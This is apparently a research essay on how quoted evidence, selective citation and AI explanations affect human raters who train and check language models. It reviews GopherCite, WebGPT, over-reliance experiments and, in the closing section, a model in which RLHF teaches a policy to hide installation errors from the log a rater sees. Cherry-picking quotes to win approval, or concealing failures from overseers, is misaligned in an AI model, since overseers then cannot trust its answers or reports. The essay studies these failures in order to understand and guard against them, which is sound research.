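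GopherCite can also quote unreliable sources, because it accepts whatever pages Google returns. The researchers did not think a list of approved sites would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every subject. Every source in the medical test was an official guideline, but Zhang and colleagues warn that even a fully supported claim can be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

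### When "supported" and "true" come apart

To see how far support differs from truth, Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out misconceptions. They rated the same answers in two ways. One set of ratings covered each claim with its quote, using the usual questions about plausibility and support. For the other, raters saw the claim without its quote, alongside the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and decided whether it was true and whether it was informative.

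| | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without quotes | not applicable | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Since 59.3% of the answers were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were true, at least 36.9% were supported, plausible and false. That is at least 62% of the answers that passed the usual rating. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, was at least 47%. All three figures could be higher, because some true answers may have failed the usual rating. They apply to questions chosen to be misleading, and the rate on ordinary questions should be much lower.

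The answer key has flaws that may have lowered GopherCite's score. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), researchers checked the benchmark against sources such as government agencies and found that it lacked some correct answers and included outdated ones. They updated 238 of the 817 entries. But even if all 238 had caused a true answer to be marked false, only about half of GopherCite's answers would have been true, still below 59.3%.

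When asked "what does drinking red bull give you?", GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page stating that the drink's slogan is "it gives you wings". Raters marked this false answer plausible and supported. GopherCite was also asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of a fireman who burns outlawed books along with the houses they are hidden in. The title shown above the quote was *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a society that bans books. Raters accepted this answer too.

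The origin of both quotes was clear, since one calls the phrase a slogan and the other comes under the title of a famous novel. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims weren't literally true. If so, they should have marked the claims unsupported under the written definition, but they seem to have taken "supported" to mean that the quote matched the answer. Menick and colleagues say that their training data had not covered such cases, so they had not found the problem when they checked data quality.

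Their deeper explanation is that there may be no text to quote in support of a true answer. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that truthfully answers "nothing happens" has no supporting passage, while a model that answers "wings" has a perfect match. The system can do well when someone has written a rebuttal. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that we use only a tenth.

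This explanation is convincing for many negative claims. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", the model would have to quote the occupation of every president. The explanation fits the Red Bull case less well, because a page listing the ingredients could support the true answer, "caffeine and sugar". The search query probably contributed to the failure too, since it repeated the slogan. Menick and colleagues propose letting the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement.

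WebGPT did much better on this benchmark, with 54% of its answers both true and informative, so rating answers with evidence doesn't necessarily lead to results as poor as GopherCite's. WebGPT could write its own searches and combine several passages in a longer answer, whereas GopherCite had to find one quote for one claim. The two teams also used different base models and scoring procedures, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

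GopherCite's low score is not evidence that it learned to deceive its raters. Before any training on ratings, only 21.2% of Gopher's answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark to catch falsehoods that models learn by imitating human text. The share of true answers fell from 31.0% to 22.4%, but only because GopherCite almost never declined to answer. True but uninformative replies made up 9.8% of Gopher's answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's. The tested version also had no reinforcement learning, although ratings were used to choose its training examples and rerank its answers.

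Training on these ratings could still teach a policy to give false answers. If responses like "wings" entered the training data with the ratings they received here, training would favour them over true answers that have no quote, even if every rater knew the responses were false.

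## Why a quote chosen by the policy tells the rater less than it seems to

WebGPT and GopherCite both prevent invented quotes, so their raters could trust that a quoted passage exists. But how much the passage should change a rater's mind also depends on how the policy chose it. A passage picked at random that supports the claim is evidence for it, but the same passage is hardly evidence if the policy searched for support and would have found some whether or not the claim was true.

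Selective quotation misleads through the choice of quotes, even though every quote is genuine. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that mutual fund companies tend to advertise their better-performing funds. Each advertised return can be accurate, but an investor who sees only those funds will think too well of the company. A policy that has learned to find quotes that fit its answer can mislead a rater in the same way without intending to.

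### What a selection can leave out

Sometimes the policy leaves out whole studies. Suppose it claims that a herbal supplement improves memory and quotes a trial in which 40 students who took it remembered more words, but three larger trials later failed to replicate the result. The quoted page may have been written before those trials, so even a rater who read all of it would not learn about them.

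A policy can also cut a qualifier. For example, it might quote "The treatment halves the risk of a stroke" word for word from a sentence that continues "in people who have already had one". This is the easiest omission to catch, because a rater who sees a few lines on either side of the quote will notice the missing words.

When good sources contradict the answer, the policy can quote a weak one that supports it. Asked whether a wild plant is safe to eat, it might quote a hiker's blog instead of a botanical garden's warning. A rater can object to the blog if the interface shows web addresses, which GopherCite's did not. Nakano and colleagues suggest that training on questions chosen to provoke errors could reduce WebGPT's use of unreliable sources, if developers pay close attention to how raters judge those sources.

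A quote can also present a contested view as settled. Scholars disagree about whether a single poet composed the *Iliad*. If a policy answers "yes" and quotes a professor who thinks so, both the source and the opinion are respectable, but the quote doesn't show the rater that other professors disagree. Menick and colleagues treat this as a special case of cherry-picking, and they describe a related failure in which a majority opinion is stated as fact. They add that standard ways of improving rating data can make the problem worse, because they reduce a range of opinions to the majority vote.

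### An illustration with 20 passages

In this invented example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and 20 passages on the web discuss it. Each passage supports the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, independently of the others. Passages that don't support the claim contradict it.

Suppose first that the rater picks one passage at random and it supports the claim. By Bayes' rule, the rater should move from 50% to 80%:

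P(true | random passage supports) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Now suppose that the policy searches all 20 passages and shows the rater one that supports the claim. For a false claim, the search fails only if all 20 passages contradict it, which has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. The policy therefore finds a supporting passage for 98.8% of false claims. It finds one for practically every true claim, since 0.2^20 is about one in a hundred trillion. The rater should barely move:

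P(true | policy found support) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.988) ≈ 0.503

A naive rater treats the policy's quote as a passage chosen at random and becomes 80% confident in the answer. If that is enough for them to accept it, they will accept 98.8% of false answers. A sceptical rater considers how easily the policy could have found such a quote for a false claim, and stays near 50%.

One remedy is to require more passages. If the rater asks for five, the policy can supply them for a false claim only when at least five of the 20 passages happen to support it. False claims have four supporting passages on average, and 37% of them have five or more. True claims have 16 on average and almost always meet the requirement, so the rater can now be about 73% confident that a claim that meets it is true (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37)).

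| Supporting passages required | False claims that meet the requirement | Confidence justified | Confidence justified if the passages were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 55.7% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 96.9% | over 99.99% |

Requiring many supporting quotes can therefore make selected quotes useful, but the number required has to suit the number of passages available. If there were 50 passages instead of 20, the policy could find five supporting passages for 98% of false claims, and a rater shown five should be only 50.5% confident that the claim is true. Requiring eight would also reject many true claims about obscure subjects, which may have only one or two passages in their favour.

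Knowing how many passages the policy opened before it found the quote would also help the rater. Suppose the policy opens passages in random order and stops at the first one that supports the claim. If that is the first passage it opens, the rater should be 80% confident. If it is the second, the passage before it contradicted the claim, so the two cancel out and the rater should stay at 50%. If it is the third, the rater should drop to 20%, because two passages contradicted the claim and only one supported it. WebGPT's browsing records contained this information, but its reward model never received them.

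The illustration makes quotes look like weak evidence because it assumes that passages support false claims fairly often. If each passage supported a false claim with probability 0.001, the policy would find a quote for about 2% of false claims, and one selected quote would justify 98% confidence. This lower probability is more realistic for a claim such as "Paris is in Spain". Quotes are least useful for popular misconceptions and disputed questions, where raters are also most likely to need help.

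The policy in the illustration may still give mostly correct answers. If it read all 20 passages and sided with the majority, it would be right more than 99% of the time. But the rater can't use the quote to distinguish this policy from one that would defend any answer. The calculation would be different if an opponent could show the rater the contradicting passages.

### When passages copy one another

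Websites often repeat one another, so five passages may amount to fewer than five pieces of evidence. Suppose the 20 passages come from only four original sources, each of which appears on five pages. A single supporting source then gives the policy five supporting passages. The policy can find such a source for 59% of false claims, up from 37%, and the rater's justified confidence falls from 73% to 63%.

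Copying can also leave the policy with less to choose from. If all 20 pages repeat a single source, they either all support the claim or all contradict it. The policy can then find five supporting passages for 20% of false claims and 80% of true ones, so a rater who sees five should be 80% confident, the same as after seeing one random passage. A rater who mistook the copies for independent random passages would be 99.9% confident.

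The worst case for the rater is a large pool of sources with many copies of each. If each of 20 independent sources appeared on five pages, one supporting source could again supply all five passages. The policy would succeed on 98.8% of false claims, the same rate as if the rater had asked for only one passage. Anyone who requires several quotes therefore needs to check that they have different origins, and different web addresses alone don't establish that.

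### How a sceptical receiver can force disclosure

Now suppose the policy can show any number of passages, instead of the number the rater asked for, and the rater knows there are 20. If it shows five supporting passages, a sceptical rater will conclude that the other 15 contradict the claim, since the policy would have shown any that supported it. With 15 passages against the claim and five in favour, the odds are about a million to one that it is false. The same five passages would justify 99.9% confidence that the claim is true if the rater had drawn them at random, and 73% if the rater had asked the policy for five.

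The policy scores better with this rater by showing every supporting passage it has, and the rater can then work out how many other passages contradict the claim. Economists call this unravelling, and two papers from 1981 set out the reasoning.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie, but may stay silent or make a vague statement such as "there are at least three apples". If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have earned more by saying so. If the seller claims at least six, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the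 statement, so the seller might as well disclose the exact number. The seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, so the disclosure doesn't depend on competition or concern for reputation.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has N pieces of information about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom proves that if the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

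Milgrom then considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown. This sceptical buyer isn't fooled, but no longer learns everything the salesman knows. A rater who reads one quote is in much the same position. If the best quote for a false claim looks just like the best quote for a true one, a sceptical rater won't be misled, but can't tell from the quote which claim is true.

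The result is less discouraging when evidence varies by degree. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that selection can make evidence more informative for an evaluator who expects it, depending on how the noise is distributed. Suppose a researcher takes 20 measurements with normally distributed errors and reports only the highest. The highest of 20 errors averages about 1.9 standard deviations above zero and varies only about half as much as the error in a single measurement. An evaluator who knows about the selection can subtract the expected excess and get a better estimate than one random measurement would give. In the illustration with 20 passages, by contrast, a passage either supports the claim or doesn't, and the policy can find a supporting passage for almost any claim.

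### What people do with selected evidence

Farina and colleagues tested these ideas on 414 students in New York. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. The rest had B, C or D, with the weaker letters more common in the yellow urn. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show up to K of them to another student, the receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, and receivers when it was more accurate. Both players knew N and K, and after each of the 30 rounds they saw all N balls.

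When the sender had only one ball to show, an A should have made the receiver 82% confident that the urn was red, and the average estimate was 82%. When the sender could choose one ball from 50, those 50 would have included an A 99.5% of the time even if the urn was yellow. If every sender had shown the best ball, the right estimate would have been close to 50%. Receivers' average estimate was 64%, so they were more sceptical than with one ball, but still too trusting.

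Some senders did not choose the best ball, which made an A more informative than this calculation assumes. The study therefore also compared receivers' estimates with the best possible responses to what senders actually did. When senders could show one ball, receivers should have lowered their estimates for equally favourable messages by about 26 points as the number of balls senders chose from rose from one to 50, but they lowered them by 17. When senders could show three, receivers should have lowered their estimates by about 43 points, but they lowered them by 28. Receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in both cases, even though they knew N and had feedback after every round. Raters of model answers usually don't know N and get no such feedback, so they might correct less.

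The size of the pool mattered as it did in the 20-passage illustration. When the sender could show three balls, the theory predicted that receivers would learn more if the sender chose from ten balls than from three, and much less if the sender chose from 50. In ten draws, a red urn yields at least three As about 90% of the time and a yellow urn only 7% of the time, so a message of three As is strong evidence for a red urn. In 50 draws, the yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time. The students' messages followed this pattern, although those chosen from 50 balls were more informative than the theory predicted.

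They were more informative partly because some senders avoided misleading the receiver. When senders could choose three balls from 50, the researchers classed 17% of senders as averse to deception. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed poor ones when it was yellow. They averaged about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who followed the selective strategy. Training a policy on a similar reward would favour the selective strategy, even if the policy initially chose less misleading evidence.

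When senders could choose which balls to show, they already showed at least 95% of the number allowed, so a rule requiring them to show their full allowance would have made little difference. Similarly, requiring a policy to supply a quote gives the rater something to read but doesn't restrict what the policy leaves out.

People can also fail to become more suspicious when someone discloses one thing and stays silent about another. In an experiment described in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected that revealing only one would make receivers more suspicious about the other, but it did not. A rater could make the same mistake with an answer that has good references for three claims and none for the fourth.

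### Whether raters and reward models meet the conditions

Unravelling requires true statements, and exact matching guarantees that quotes are worded accurately. But Milgrom's full-disclosure result also requires that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Developers could partly verify this for a policy by recording which pages it opened. GopherCite's software chose up to ten pages from Google's results, so a rater could at least have learned how many were available. A policy that writes its own searches, as WebGPT did, could learn to avoid pages likely to disagree with it, and its record would then contain no withheld evidence.

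If the rater can't tell whether the policy ignored a contrary study or never found one, the rater can no longer assume the worst from its silence. Farina and colleagues trace this explanation for concealment to a 1985 model by Dye. Milgrom also suggested treating N as a random number that the buyer can't verify, but did not develop the idea. In a simple version of their model, Farina and colleagues found that the main predictions still hold when only the sender knows N, but their experiment did not test this.

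The receiver also has to know what could have been shown. Grossman notes that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them, but that some buyers don't know what to ask. A house, for example, can have countless possible defects. A rater who knows how memory research works will ask whether anyone has replicated the trial of 40 students, but another may not know that this matters and so will not notice that the answer is missing.

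Even raters who know what to ask need instructions that let them count missing evidence against an answer. WebGPT's raters were not asked to consider what else the model had found. GopherCite's raters could mark a claim unsupported if they needed more information, and a rater who applied that rule strictly could reject almost any answer because other web pages might contradict it. But a rater that strict would probably have failed GopherCite's qualifying test, which measured agreement with the researchers.

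A reward model learns to predict raters' choices. If raters consistently marked down answers whose only evidence was one weak quote, the reward model could learn to do the same, but it can't learn to penalise omissions that raters never noticed.

Raters' scepticism also has to affect the reward before it can change the policy. Grossman's seller discloses the number of apples because he can predict what the buyer will think. A policy will learn to include contrary evidence only if raters tend to prefer answers that include it. Suppose two answers about the memory supplement quote the same successful trial, and one also mentions the three failures. A sceptical rater prefers the fuller answer and so trains the policy to disclose failures, but a naive rater may prefer the shorter answer because it seems more certain, and so train the policy to omit them.

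Developers could instead require the policy to show the strongest contrary passage it has read, so that raters don't have to know what to ask. Grossman sees the same advantage for buyers in laws that require sellers to disclose defects. But he warns that broad disclosure laws lead sellers to include irrelevant information and to disclose so much that buyers struggle to interpret it. A policy could likewise satisfy a broad rule by adding a dozen minor caveats, and a rater with ten minutes might never reach the failed trials.

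## How human raters respond to evidence from the system they are rating

In Farina and colleagues' urn experiment, receivers knew that the sender wanted a high estimate but still trusted the chosen balls too much. Raters of model answers have a further reason to trust what they see, because the system is often right. A rater who always agrees with such a system will get most ratings right but will also approve every wrong answer.

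Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information against it. Another is confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, expect both to affect people who supervise AI systems.

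Raters make mistakes on hard questions even without an aid, so agreeing with an aid's wrong answer doesn't prove that the aid misled them. *Human-AI Complementarity* therefore counts over-reliance only when raters do worse with an aid than without it on the items that the aid gets wrong. Measuring this requires a comparison group with no aid, and separate results for the items the aid got right and wrong.

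### Equal averages, different mistakes

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to verify. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true.

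One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that an automatic search ranked as most relevant. A third group saw the claims with a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those ten paragraphs. A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

The paragraphs raised average accuracy from 59% to 73%, and the explanations raised it to 74%. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 with the explanations. ChatGPT's verdict was right on only 78% of the claims, and the two aids had very different effects when it was wrong. The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly.

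| Help | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. This is hard to see in the average because fewer than a quarter of the explanations were wrong, and it would be harder to see with a more accurate system. If ChatGPT had been right 95% of the time and the figures in the table had stayed the same, people with explanations would have averaged 84% accuracy and people with paragraphs 78%. The people with explanations would still have accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts.

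For training, it matters how much more often raters approve right answers than wrong ones. Suppose ChatGPT's verdict is the answer being rated. People who read the explanation agreed with the verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points. People who read only the paragraphs reached the same verdict as ChatGPT 79% and 46% of the time, a gap of 33 points. With no help, the gap was 10 points. Both aids improved the ratings, but the paragraphs improved them more, even though the two groups had almost the same average accuracy. A person who agreed with every verdict would have been right 78% of the time, more often than either group, but the gap would have been zero.

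People who trusted wrong explanations often wrote that they knew nothing about the topic or that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. When people without the paragraphs did overrule a wrong explanation, they did so most often because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed it. A stronger model may not contradict itself this way, so raters can't rely on contradictions to spot its wrong explanations.

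People who saw the paragraphs as well as the explanation had 43% accuracy on the wrong verdicts, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation, but the groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance. The people shown both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs. The fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, which removed the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit from right ones.

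### Quotes with and without a conclusion

Si and colleagues studied people who check facts for themselves, while *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, studied rating directly. Its raters judged whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. A separate fact-checking model split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence for and against them, and quoted web pages word for word. It then explained its reasoning and gave a verdict and a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this output. There were ten groups of about 72 people, and everyone could also search the web.

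The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these, and unaided raters did better.

| Shown to raters | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

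(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy.)

The quotes made raters more accurate when the assistant was right and did not measurably reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but lowered raters' accuracy well below the unaided level when it was wrong. Raters approved right verdicts more often than wrong ones by 33 percentage points with no help, 43 with quotes, and about 31 with everything in the bottom row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were therefore no better than unaided raters at telling the assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones, although their overall accuracy was slightly higher.

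This is good evidence that quotes can improve ratings. Search results alone left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%, so the improvement seems to have come from picking out the useful sentences. But of the nine kinds of help tested, only quotes raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023), and with that many comparisons, one such result is more likely to occur by chance.

Quotes also stopped making a significant difference as raters gained practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing these raters the assistant's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

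Warnings and the offer of higher pay did not prevent over-reliance. The interface displayed warnings in several places that the assistant's output could be misleading. In another test, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong.

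### When raters know the system is usually right

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Recchia and colleagues tested raters who had a good reason to defer. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first estimated the probability of each option. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a new estimate.

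Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group chose the right option 73% of the time and the other group 74%, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after 20 minutes of research per question, both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted all of its answers.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many participants treated finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if a search would probably have found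 one if the answer were wrong, and a non-expert with 20 minutes could easily miss one when researching a surgical or legal question.

For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged which of the research questions it suggested would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, only 39% would. A system can therefore misdirect a rater's search by suggesting poor research questions.

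The participants' own searches gave them independent evidence, but they had already read GPT-4's answer, which probably affected what they looked for and how they interpreted what they found. The experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing the answer, so it can't show how much of the rise in confidence was due to confirmation bias.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 result by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, so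 the result may not show that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

People using that strategy can outperform the model without checking its arguments. Someone who knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and defers to a model that is right on 75% of the rest, will be right 80% of the time. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything that person knows. The message counts are only indirect evidence, because harder questions could also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in a reading-comprehension test, where participants were unlikely to know the answers already.

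The wording of the task may also affect how far people rely on a system. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers claims from fact-checking websites, with a model's verdict and level of certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation, and everyone could open the two documents the model had used. In early pilots, participants had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute time limit.

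Even with the new question, participants most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether the model was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the system less relied on the documents more. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants tried to judge a source's reliability from the text. These are mainly reports of what people found useful, and a document can feel useful without making a judgement more accurate.

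Both of these 2026 papers used models much weaker than current ones. Recchia and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and Warren and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Stronger models should make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder for a non-expert to find.

### What the experiments can and cannot separate

Aids differ in whether they include a verdict, whether they are source text or an argument, and who chose the evidence. Most of the experiments change more than one of these at once. For example, the explanations in the study by Si and colleagues contained both an argument and a verdict, so the results can't show which of the two misled people.

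*Human-AI Complementarity* partly separates the effect of the assistant's verdict from the effect of its evidence. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, raters who saw only its verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters, as did raters who saw only its quotes and reasoning, but both differences could have been due to chance. The harm was statistically clear when the verdict came with a confidence score, and it was larger when the verdict came with quotes and reasoning. Raters may find a bare verdict easier to dismiss than one with apparent support.

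In both studies, source text helped raters more than argument did. It raised their accuracy when the system was right and did not lower it when the system was wrong. However, the paragraphs that Si and colleagues supplied took more than twice as long to read as the explanations, and people who read the paragraphs were more confident in their judgements, including the wrong ones.

Neither study tested the effect of who chose the evidence. The Wikipedia paragraphs came from an automatic search, and the quotes for the Gemini sentences came from an assistant that had learned to look for evidence on both sides. Nobody had trained either system to make the claim look true. The finding that quotes do little harm when the system is wrong may therefore not apply when the policy being rated selects the quotes, as in WebGPT and GopherCite.

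In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. For the rest, where evidence was missing by accident, people who relied on the paragraphs were much less accurate. Selective quotation could do more damage, because it would leave out the evidence whose absence makes a wrong answer look right.

A direct test would show every rater the same set of true and false answers, with the same number of quotes in the same format. Half of the raters would see quotes chosen by the policy that wrote the answers, and the other half would see quotes chosen by a separate searcher. If the first group accepted more false answers, the difference would be due to who chose the evidence.

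### Citations in ordinary use

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes are not told to check its sources, and they rarely do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations from a search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

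Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Random citations increased trust less than relevant ones, but this difference can only have come from participants who looked at the web addresses. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the address, which they did for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the rest, they could not have known whether the citations were relevant.

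The experiment measured trust but not accuracy, so it can't show whether people believed more false answers. But because the researchers assigned the citations at random, the experiment is good evidence that the mere presence of a citation makes people trust an answer more.

Answers that raters find more useful can also have worse citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 trained annotators examine how four commercial search chatbots answered 1,450 queries. The annotators first rated how helpful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then checked its citations. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

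| System | Perceived usefulness | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Across the four systems, usefulness and citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, but four is a small sample, and the systems differed in many other ways. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't assume people like bad citations. Bing Chat often copied text from the pages it cited, so its citations matched its sentences, but the copied text did not always answer the question. Asked about the evolution of society, for example, it copied material about biological evolution. The study is better evidence that annotators can find an answer useful when its citations are poor. Annotators rated YouChat's answers the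 most useful, although citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides much more data on preferences. Between March and May 2025, users of a public website put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and could vote for the better answer. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with extra terms for features of the answers. Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient for citations was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead on the researchers' normalised scale would win about 55% of the time if the two answers were otherwise equal.

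For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot even for someone who opened the page, because the page covered a related subject or the claim differed only slightly from what it said.

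These votes don't prove that adding citations causes people to prefer an answer. Longer answers also tended to win, and so did models that retrieved more web pages, and those models usually cited more pages too. In the randomised experiment by Ding and colleagues, going from one citation to five made no difference to trust. People may respond differently when they see two answers side by side, but there is stronger evidence that having a citation matters than that having more of them does.

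Paid raters with written instructions may check citations more carefully than these users did. But a vote between two answers is the same kind of data that RLHF uses, and Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could train reward models on their votes to evaluate new systems. They also suggest adding objective measures, such as whether each citation supports its claim. Without such measures, a reward model would probably learn to score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones.

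## What the reward favours when the rater sees only part of the picture

Raters who judge an answer by its quotes don't see what the policy left out, and training pushes the policy towards whatever looks best to them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what this kind of training favours in general. Their examples involve software logs instead of quotations, but the raters have a similar problem. The policy has access to everything that happened, the rater sees only part of it, and the policy's actions affect which part.

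### A rater who judges from a log

In their model, s stands for everything that happens when the policy acts, and G(s) is its true value, the total reward the rater would give after seeing all of it. But the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. From this the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind the log, and values the log at the average of G over that belief:

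V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The rater compares two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with V as the score. Standard RLHF assumes the rater has seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns V instead of G. The policy that maximises this learned reward is the one whose logs look best on average.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards. It can stop there, try the installation with normal logging, or try it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The drivers earn 1 point and a working CUDA installation earns 10 more. A failed installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses another 1. Suppose the installation works half the time.

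A successful installation shows up in the log either way, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. If a rater who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely, they value it at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
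| Try CUDA, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and already suspects them. The rater would prefer normal logging only if they were more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure. If hiding a failure carried no extra penalty, nothing short of certainty would be enough. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with these numbers and an artificial rater, the policy learned to hide its errors.

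### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

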